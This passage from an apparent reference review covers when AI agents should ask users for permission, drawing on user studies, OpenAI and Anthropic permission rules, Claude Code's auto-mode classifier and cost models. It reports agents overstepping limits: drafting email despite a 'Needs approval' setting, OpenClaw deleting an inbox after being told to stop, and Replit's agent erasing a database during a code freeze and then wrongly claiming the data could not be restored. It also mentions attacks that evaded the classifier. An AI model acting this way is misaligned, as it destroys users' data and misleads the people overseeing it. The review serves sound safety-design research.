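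The 36 participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason, given for 79 of the 149, was that the app didn't seem to need the access. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Others were uncomfortable sharing the information. Software practitioners give much the same reasons when they refuse an agent's requests.

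These people had accepted the permissions when they installed the apps, yet they objected once they saw how the apps used them, so their acceptance didn't reliably show what they wanted. Their objections may not be fully reliable either, because blocking a request in an interview has no consequences for them. On a real phone, it can stop an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues mention an earlier system for withholding data that disrupted a third of the apps its developers tested.

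The phones could not have asked about every request either. Apps used the 12 permissions an average of 213 times an hour, and Wijesekera and colleagues judged that even the requests that exposed sensitive data were too frequent to ask about each time. They also argued against asking only the first time an app requests access, because someone who agrees while using the app may not expect it to keep collecting the same information later, when the phone is in their pocket.

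## Do current agents ask when users expect them to?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents still ask before taking, or refuse to take, some of the actions people care most about, such as purchases and permanent deletions. For most other steps, users received fewer permission requests as 2026 went on. OpenAI added ways for users to approve actions in advance, and Anthropic made automated review the default in most of its apps. Whether an agent asks before sending an email can now depend more on the product and its settings than on the email.

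### The companies' published rules

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, contains an early version of these rules. OpenAI sorted the actions of Operator, a web-browsing agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, and required safeguards such as explicit confirmation for the riskier ones. Its examples included financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events.

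OpenAI's current guide, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, covers outside services that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as an email account. Under the guide, an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. These criteria are close to the visibility, privacy and permanence that participants in the studies above cared about. They don't include whether the action fits the task, although a poor fit put off two-thirds of the software practitioners.

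Depending on the account and the app, users can choose from up to four settings:

- ChatGPT always asks, even before reading.
- It reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- It takes low-risk actions without asking.
- It takes all supported actions without asking. OpenAI doesn't offer this as a setting for the whole account, but it may be available for a single app.

Under the low-risk setting, OpenAI determines which actions count as low-risk. ChatGPT may ask about the others or refuse to take them.

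Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an extension that lets Claude operate websites in the user's browser. The user can approve each action, leave the decisions to automated review or skip approvals, but some rules apply in all three modes. The table compares the two companies' rules as of late 2026.

| Action | ChatGPT with connected apps | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | May need extra review | Prohibited |
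| Sending a message | May need extra review | Depends on the mode |
| Deleting | May need extra review | Needs explicit permission if permanent |
| Entering or sharing sensitive data | May need extra review | Needs explicit permission; card and identity data prohibited |
| Changing accounts or access | May need extra review | Needs explicit permission to change permission settings or grant authorisations; creating accounts prohibited |

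Under OpenAI's rules, an action "may" need review, so someone who reads the guide can't tell whether ChatGPT will ask about a particular email. Anthropic's fixed rules are clearer, but they don't mention messages. In the browser side panel, automated review is the default, so an email can be sent without the user seeing it if the review finds nothing unsafe. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely, or switch to approving each action, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The students who objected to the unreviewed email would have had to know this advice beforehand.

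In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic prohibited permanent deletions in every mode, but Claude can now make them with explicit permission. The new rule fits the views of the many practitioners who were reluctant to allow deletion but didn't rule it out.

Other rules cover particular settings. Claude asks before it opens a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build for their staff need a person's approval by default before they change anything, but whoever builds the agent can alter this. Users can also exchange text messages with Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, but a Dot can't text anyone else through that feature, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The question of whether it should ask before texting others that way therefore doesn't arise.

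### Paying now and paying later

The two companies differ most on payments. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a digital wallet for agents, at first for the Dots of US Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that every purchase will get a security check and that agents can pay without seeing the user's card details. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan.

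For the hotel booking, this would let the user see the price before paying, although the agent might still need to point out that the room is non-refundable. With Claude in Chrome, the agent could find the room but the user would have to pay for it. That is what 32% of people in Accenture's survey want: they would let an agent choose a product but would make the payment themselves. Neither arrangement suits someone who wants washing powder reordered whenever it is cheap. OpenAI expects users to be able to delegate more over time.

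The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, lets people set limits on an agent's purchases in advance. In its original form, the buyer signs digital records called mandates, using cryptography that reveals any later change. If the buyer is present, they sign a mandate for the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later, the buyer signs a mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent can complete the purchase once something meets them.

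A signed mandate gives the merchant and the payment company evidence of what the buyer authorised, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account. But it contains only the conditions the buyer stated. If the hotel user signs a limit of €150 a night, the mandate doesn't show whether that includes city tax or whether the user would have accepted a non-refundable room.

### Constant requests or a hidden reviewer

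In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 to check whether the agents' behavior matched the published rules. The five were ChatGPT in ordinary chat, ChatGPT in agent mode, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the Claude chatbot, and Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. Where a product had permission settings, the researchers gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder, tried each setting, and then withdrew access to see whether the agent lost it.

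They found that users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and automated review that users could barely see or control. They found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, which asked about every action that had a permission setting. Agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat needed permission to do so.

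OpenAI has since changed both products. Its current guide describes an "Always allow" option for some personal accounts, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that agent mode is no longer available.

Codex let users turn automated review on and off, and it was off by default. But the setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't leave file edits to the reviewer while personally approving emails.

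The Claude chatbot had three settings for each kind of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner found that Claude created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log listed the action as requiring no approval, and when they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The other two settings always allowed or always blocked an action, so no setting guaranteed that Claude would ask the user.

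Few people would object to this draft, because the user had asked for it and could delete it, and nobody else could see it. The agent may also have judged correctly what the user wanted. But a person who chooses "Needs approval" has already said what they want, and they can't tell which later actions the software will treat as exceptions.

Once users had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it if the user reopened it. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstall the app.

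These tests cover only two companies. The software changes every few weeks, so some of the problems found in mid-2026 may since have been fixed.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 alternatives that researchers proposed from 2024 to 2026. Twelve required little effort from users, 11 expressed limits in a precise formal language, and 12 enforced those limits without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none did all three.

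The three aims conflict. A user can easily write "don't email clients", but software can't enforce that instruction without a list of addresses. If an AI model writes the list, it may leave out a former client the user had in mind. Enforcement is predictable when the user writes the list, but few people will bother. Michael and Roesner still think a system can achieve all three aims, because several systems already achieve two.

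The research systems were weaker than the commercial ones at letting users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Only six of the 21 clearly let them do so. This is a serious gap if, as the earlier evidence suggests, people become more permissive with experience and sometimes regret what they have allowed.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic has documented its automated review in more detail than most. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that when Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code still asked before every file change and command by default. New sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans began to use auto mode by default on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would do the same a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

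Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which Claude Code considers each action:

1. It checks the user's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule produces a permission request, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder without review. The first time the agent tries to read something outside that folder, Claude Code asks the user.
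3. It sends almost everything else to a second model, called the classifier, which either approves or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier therefore usually blocks a doubtful action instead of sending it to the user, and the agent may then find a safer route or ask. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. OpenAI's published criteria don't include whether an action fits the task.

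When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, the classifier sees the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of web pages and files the agent has read. This protects it from hostile text in those sources. But the classifier may then lack facts it needs, so Claude Code supplies some separately. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result.

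Users can approve a blocked action in conversation, but they have to be specific. For example, a "force push" replaces a software project's shared history with the agent's version and can erase colleagues' work. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't unblock the action unless the user also names the branch (the line of development that the agent will overwrite). Even then, the approval normally covers only one action. Such approval is much narrower than the implied authority a human agent would have.

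Some of the default rules draw distinctions that the surveys did not. The classifier blocks the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. The practitioners who were reluctant to allow deletion might well accept that distinction, but their survey asked about deletion in general.

Other defaults may surprise users. Auto mode allows an ordinary push, even to the main branch. A push sends the agent's changes to the shared copy of the project, where colleagues can see them and other software may start using them. A user who wants to review the changes first has to add an "ask" rule. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, so users receive fewer requests for missing facts as well as for permission.

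Anthropic argues that automated review is safer than asking users, who approve 97% of permission requests. In the study where professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers allowed and missed six that they refused. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past auto mode's classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

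Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may use manual approval for riskier work.

These tests all measure protection from dangerous actions, not how often auto mode lets through a harmless step that the user wanted to see first. An agent that sends a polite, accurate email without asking would do well on Anthropic's measures but could still cause delegation regret.

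### What users complain about

Complaints also show where agents' behavior differs from what users expect. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They read a sample to identify the kinds of failure people described, then used a language model to classify every post, finding 6,623 reports of failures in 4,367 posts.

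Mittal and colleagues included posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, even if the result was good. They excluded posts that only complained about weak coding ability. They sorted the reports into 23 categories, five of which concern permission.

| Failure | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acting outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
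| Under-escalation | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Over-escalation | 81 | 1.2% |

The category of ignored instructions includes cases where users had told the agent to "ask before editing". Some failures to ask are therefore probably counted there, and the 4.2% may leave out the cases where the user's expectation was clearest.

Mittal and colleagues used a model to write short scenarios based on the posts. In one scenario about under-escalation, a user asks for a few small code changes and expects to see them before anything else happens. The agent makes the changes and immediately pushes them to the shared copy. Auto mode now permits an ordinary push like this by default. In a scenario about over-escalation, the user has already allowed an agent to edit files, but the agent keeps presenting plans and waiting for confirmation, so the user spends most of the session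 clicking "continue".

Reports of under-escalation outnumber reports of over-escalation by more than three to one, but the posts can't show how often agents ask too little or too much. They cover only failures that people wrote about, and nobody knows how many tasks went smoothly. People are also more likely to post about a lost file than about an unnecessary click. Most of the communities focus on coding or running language models, so the posts contain little about shopping or personal email. The classifier missed about a third of the failures in a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

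A follow-up study shows that a category's share of Reddit reports can be a misleading guide to how many users have experienced it. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced agent users descriptions and scenarios for five categories each, and asked whether they had experienced each kind of failure. Participants were no more likely to have experienced the categories that were common on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship). For example, excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had encountered it.

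When asked at the start to describe a time when an agent had gone wrong, only half of the participants described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Their accounts mentioned 14 of the 23 categories, although at least one participant recognised each category after reading a scenario. Asking people an open question about permission may therefore reveal only the failures they happen to remember.

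Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice, from 1 to 5. Over-escalation had an average severity of 1.93, significantly lower than the other categories. Bypassing a security control had one of the highest, at 4.24. Under-escalation was among the failures rated more serious and harder to notice than average. Mittal and colleagues don't list acting outside the task among the categories that stood out for severity.

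In general, the harder a failure was to notice, the more serious people considered it. Permission requests are supposed to show users consequential actions before they happen. When an agent fails to ask, the user may learn of the action only from its effects, whereas an unnecessary request appears on the screen.

These results suggest that one failure to ask matters more to people than one unnecessary request, but they don't show how many unnecessary requests people would accept to prevent one failure. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, and nearly half of all participants were software engineers. Some participants rated failures they had not experienced but thought plausible, and they tended to rate them about 0.6 of a point more serious than people who had experienced them. People who had experienced a failure may have learned how to recover from it. Those who had the worst failures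 may also have stopped using agents, which would have excluded them from the study.

One participant who had seen an agent exceed its authority discarded all its changes and redid the intended fix by hand. They then began stating each task's limits explicitly and checking every change rather than trusting the agent's summary. Even so, they called the failure only "slightly serious" and were somewhat likely to delegate again. A failure can therefore create a good deal of extra work even when the user gives it a low severity rating.

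Failures outside coding may involve other people more directly. Michael and Roesner cite Johana Bhuiyan's September 2026 report in *The Guardian* that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. Sellers often have to give buyers an address, so an agent could treat doing so as part of the task. But a seller may want to choose who gets the address and when, and can't take it back afterward.

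### An instruction and an enforced limit

The deleted inbox mentioned at the start of this reference shows why telling an agent to ask may not be enough. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described the incident in public posts in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she confirmed.

This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds the limit, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. By Yue's account, compaction dropped her instruction to wait. OpenClaw began deleting messages and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer to shut it down.

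Yue's rule and her orders to stop existed only as sentences in the conversation. They could work only if they remained in the text the model received and the model followed them. Nothing outside the model would have prevented a deletion otherwise.

An enforced limit works in the software that carries out the model's tool calls. That software could have held every request to delete a message until Yue clicked "allow", or the agent's access to the mailbox could have excluded deletion. The model would still have lost her instruction and might have tried to delete everything, but the messages would have stayed in the mailbox.

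Automated review doesn't fully solve this problem. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for a "hard guarantee". It says Claude Code checks "deny" and explicit "ask" rules before the classifier sees an action, so these rules don't depend on what remains in either model's context.

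An agent can also break an instruction that is still in the conversation. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent shouldn't change anything, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had repeated his instructions, and the agent later wrote that it had violated them. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

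One agent apparently lost an instruction and the other disregarded one, but restricting the agents' access could have prevented both incidents. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications. An agent confined to a development database cannot reach customers' records, even if it ignores a code freeze.

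Enforced limits also have weaknesses. Claude Code's rules match commands as they are written, and the same command can often be written in more than one way. Anthropic warns that in Code Mode, where Claude writes a program that can carry out several actions, Claude can run commands in forms the rules don't match. Running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what any command can reach, avoids some of this. But Anthropic describes sandboxing as demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

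A strict limit can also prevent what the user wants. If Yue had blocked all deletion, OpenClaw could have suggested messages to delete but could not have deleted them, even after she agreed. Requiring her approval for each deletion would have respected what she asked for, but in an inbox with thousands of old messages, it could have produced thousands of permission requests.

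## How often should an agent stop to ask?

If an agent asks separately before deleting each of 1,000 old emails, and each answer takes nine seconds, the user will spend two and a half hours answering. If it never asks, a single wrong deletion might do the user more harm than losing that time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this kind of choice as a comparison of expected costs and benefits, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

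Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but a question slows down someone who did want the appointment. The two cut-off points depend on how these drawbacks compare, which varies with the situation. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts.

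### A rule for a single action

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an agent that is about to take an action and can either go ahead or ask first. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the user objects to the action.
- *d* is the chance that a user who objects will refuse when asked, rather than approve by mistake.
- *L* is the cost of the unwanted action.
- *c* is the cost of the request, such as the time it takes to read and answer.

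If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the user always pays *c*, and still suffers the loss if they object but approve anyway. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that a request can be expected to prevent.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Let *c* be 9 seconds, close to the average for people with standing rules in Yan's study. Let *d* be 0.6, about the share of overreach that people blocked there when they answered every request. That share isn't a true measurement of *d*, because some people who approved may have welcomed the action. Let *p* be 0.02, meaning the user objects to one action in 50.

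| Time needed to repair the mistake | Expected time saved by asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.02 × 0.6 × 300 = 3.6 seconds | Act |
| 12.5 minutes | 0.02 × 0.6 × 750 = 9 seconds | Neither |
| 30 minutes | 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,800 = 21.6 seconds | Ask |

The break-even point depends heavily on *p*, the chance of an objection. If an action fits the task poorly and *p* rises to one in ten, asking is justified when a mistake would take more than two and a half minutes to repair.

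Unlike LookOut, this rule doesn't include the option of doing nothing. But if the user will almost certainly refuse, the agent should usually drop the idea without asking.

A request can also take much longer than nine seconds. An agent that stops to ask while the user is at lunch may sit idle for an hour. Timing matters even when the user is at the computer. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer emails before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the email was longer.

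### Attention runs out

Approval fatigue lowers *d* as requests multiply. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, the refusal rate was 17% early on and 5% later. If *d* is 17% and the other numbers are unchanged, a mistake would have to waste 44 minutes before a request was worthwhile. If *d* is 5%, it would have to waste two and a half hours.

When the user is tired, a low *d* makes asking less useful, but it doesn't make the action any safer. The agent then needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on the user's attention, such as a rule that blocks the action or a reliable way to undo it.

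Each request can also make later ones less effective. Suppose one more request lowers *d* by 0.02 for 20 later requests, each about a possible 30-minute mistake. The expected loss from those mistakes rises by 20 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 1,800 = 14.4 seconds. In total, the request then loses the user 23.4 seconds, which is more than the 21.6 seconds it saves.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. An automated guard scored each action's risk and sent those above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

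| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan's calculation left out fatigue, the best policy was to ask about almost everything, because it treated letting through the worst actions as 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary request. When the calculation included fatigue, asking about every action let through a larger number of dangerous ones than asking about roughly two-thirds of all actions.

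The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not measure real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. The best share for everyday use would probably be much lower than two-thirds, because about two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while most steps an agent takes are routine.

People can miss problems even before repeated requests tire them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also checking the agent's choices and anticipating the consequences. Someone rushing to book a flight may review even the first request poorly.

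### What the rule leaves out

The rule measures losses by the time the user needs to repair them. If an agent tells a colleague's secret to the rest of the office, the user may have nothing to repair, but the colleague has been harmed. Other losses fall on the user but can't be measured in minutes, such as a deleted photograph of a parent who has died. A designer could give such losses a very large *L*, but would have to choose the value by moral judgement.

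Very rare disasters are also hard to handle. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of being unwanted and would then waste 1,000 hours of work. With *d* at 0.6, a request saves an expected 216 seconds, so the agent should ask. If the true chance is one in a million, the request saves about two seconds, and the agent should go ahead without asking. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a new kind of action, so a fixed requirement to ask is safer than a calculation.

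The agent also has to estimate *p*, and an agent that has misunderstood the user will tend to underestimate it. People also differ in which actions they consider safe. When Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles, it rated 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one.

Finally, the rule gives no value to being asked about an action the user would have approved. The students who regretted that an agent had sent an adequate email seemed to value being asked. A designer could add that value to the left side of the rule. If being asked about an email is worth more than nine seconds to someone, the agent should ask them even when the draft would certainly be acceptable.

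### Checking a long task at intervals

The rule applies to one action at a time, as in Horvitz's work. But in a long task, a mistake in the second step can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked out when a user should check an agent's progress over a whole task.

They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually followed the same sequence:

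1. They confirmed whether the result was what they wanted.
2. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going back to the beginning and looking for the first wrong step.
3. They corrected the agent by explaining what to change.
4. They waited while the agent redid the work from that step.

Seven of the eight disliked being able to confirm only at the end. One said that checking every step would be no better, because "I'd rather do it myself."

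The team then built a model that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. In the model, each step has a probability of success, and each part of the sequence takes a certain time. Frequent checks take up more of the user's time but leave fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake. The model compares the possible intervals between checks, working backwards from the end of the task.

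It makes four main assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong, the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip straight to the error, mistakes carry over into later steps, and a correct result at one check means all earlier steps were correct. Real tasks don't always fit these assumptions. In one hotel booking, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections, which was arguably a worse choice but not clearly an error.

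Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them.

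Checks during the task reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average than under the other arrangement, because people had to review only the latest steps.

The test favored frequent checking because six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. The success rates used in the model imply that the agent would complete a whole task without error only about a third of the time. In the team's simulation of a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when they succeeded 99% of the time. These checks are therefore less useful for saving time when an agent is more reliable.

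Another simulation suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact position. In tasks where every step was equally reliable, using the best number of checks but placing them at random took only slightly longer than following the model's schedule. When some steps are much more error-prone than others, the model clusters its checks around those steps.

All these checks come after the agent has acted, so they reduce wasted work but can't stop the agent from sending an email two steps before the check. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. An agent booking a trip might then show its progress every few steps and also stop before it pays.

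### Asking only about sensitive messages

An agent can also save the user's attention by asking only when it detects a particular risk. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomy Matters* with 450 people in the United States. An agent wrote messages for each participant in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had already given it three facts they were happy to share and three they didn't want the others to know.

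The experiment had nine versions. The agent could use all six facts, only the harmless ones, or none. It asked before sending each message, never asked, or asked only when a second model flagged a message as possibly sensitive.

When the agent had access to all six facts, people rated their privacy concern 0.79 points lower on a seven-point scale if it asked selectively than if it asked every time. They also rated their trust in it 0.49 points higher. The difference in willingness to use it was not statistically significant. An agent that never asked scored about the same as one that always asked.

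These advantages did not extend to agents without the private facts. When the agent had no personal information, the estimates imply that selective asking left people about one point more concerned than asking every time. This may be because an agent with nothing sensitive to flag sends nearly everything without asking. For an agent that always asked, withholding the private facts reduced concern by 1.39 points. Limiting what an agent can see may therefore reassure people more than having it ask at the right moments.

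Selective asking also relies on the second model to spot the right messages. Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 participants who received no correct warning even though a message contained something private, so the results exclude people for whom the detector failed every time it was needed.

Even then, many people missed leaks. Every participant whose agent had all six facts saw it write a message containing something they had marked as private, but 37% didn't notice anything sensitive. Of the 100 people in the two groups that could edit messages, 65 noticed something sensitive and 58 removed at least one private item. That 58% catch rate is close to the 0.6 used for *d* above.

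### Making a request easier to check

A clearer display could make checking quicker, more accurate or both. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for better ways to show people what an agent had done. They ran three studies with a web-browsing agent, each involving 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan and had to approve irreversible actions, but they still missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it guessed, and only three participants noticed.

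The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of its steps. Several people who missed an error said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

In the third study, the team added the checklist to the agent's usual log, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist, compared with 271 seconds with the log alone. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the checklist and 73% without it. Participants who accepted an incorrect answer were more confident with the checklist, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

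All these differences are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. People in the studies mostly judged whether a finished answer was correct, rather than whether to let an agent act. If the pattern holds for permission requests, a better display would lower *c* but barely raise *d*, and people would feel more confident about the mistakes they approved.

### Alternatives to yes or no

Some designs give users more choice than a two-button permission request, or don't require them to answer. The table is based on how each design works, because these studies did not test the designs against one another.

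| Design | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Editable draft | Messages, posts, forms and calendar entries | Reading private data; large numbers of small actions |
| Preview of the effect | Payments, bulk changes and deletions | Running a program whose effects are hard to predict |
| Grouped approval | Many similar actions; plans with known steps | Steps that depend on what the agent finds later |
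| Delay with a cancel button | Outgoing messages and small changes while the user is present | Urgent actions; work done while the user is away |
| Undo | Edits, settings and files moved to the trash | Messages someone has read; data the agent has disclosed |

A draft is useful when the user wants the action but not exactly as the agent proposes it. The people who removed private items from their messages could still take part in the conversation, but a yes-or-no request would have made them choose between revealing the item and sending nothing. Four of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar feature in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back so a person can change an action's details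 or add information.

An agent can also do only part of a task when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and let the user choose. An agent that isn't certain which invoice a user wants to pay could open the list of unpaid invoices.

Previews make requests more informative but slower to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most informative request increased the share of violations that participants refused by about 31 percentage points, but added about 17 seconds to each decision. If users object to one action in 50, the extra time is worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than about 46 minutes of the user's time. Detailed previews therefore make more sense for large payments and bulk deletions than for every edit.

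Grouping actions into one request reduces the time a user spends approving each one. If a user can check a list of 50 old newsletters in a minute, each deletion takes 1.2 seconds of attention instead of nine. This works only if the user would still notice the one email they want to keep, which becomes less likely as the list grows. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also wanted the agent to ask its clarifying questions in a single interruption.

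Approving a plan is another way to approve several actions at once, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than they reject individual actions. But a user who approves "book a hotel near the venue" hasn't said whether they would accept a non-refundable room if the agent later finds that nothing else is left.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. A user who is happy with the action doesn't have to do anything, but because silence counts as consent, someone who has left the room approves everything. LookOut, by contrast, apologised and disappeared without acting if the user didn't answer its question. That is the safer default for a payment, though a user who stepped away briefly could miss out on a hotel room.

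Email needs particular care because a countdown can protect the user only until the message is sent. A one-minute delay would give a user at the computer time to cancel the message. But if the agent writes emails overnight, the user needs drafts to review in the morning.

Being able to undo an action reduces *L*. If restoring a file from the trash takes one minute instead of the 30 needed to recreate it, the expected saving from asking falls from 21.6 seconds to 0.72, and the agent can reasonably move the file without asking. But the user has to learn what the agent did in time to reverse it. A trash folder that keeps files for 30 days doesn't help someone who first looks for a missing tax document six months later, so the agent should also list the files it has moved.

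## Can an agent learn limits that the user never stated?

The rule in the previous section needs an estimate of *p*, the chance that the user objects to an action. An agent that could estimate *p* well for each user could ask only about the actions that user cares about. Researchers have tried predicting a user's decisions from earlier ones, extending one approval to similar actions, looking for choices the user has left open, and judging from the task and general norms. Each approach has had some success in tests, but the tests rarely compare an agent's behavior with what real users expected to be asked about.

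### Predicting a person's decisions

Wu and colleagues used the data-sharing answers from their participant study to build a model that combines two methods to predict whether a person will allow a request.

In the first, in-context learning, a language model works from examples in its prompt and needs no retraining. The prompt gives the person's age group, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy, along with past requests and the person's answers to them. The model (OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025) then predicts the person's answer to a new request and gives a confidence score.

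The second method is collaborative filtering, which shopping and film sites use to recommend things that similar customers liked. The software represents each person and each request as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers to fit the known answers. It then combines the two lists into a score and predicts "yes" if the score is above a threshold. If people who refuse to share their social security number with a tax tool also tend to refuse to share bank details, the software can predict the second refusal from the first.

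Wu and colleagues combined the methods by adding the most confident collaborative-filtering predictions to the language model's prompt as extra examples. Only 35.0% of requests had a prediction confident enough to use, and adding the less confident predictions made the results worse.

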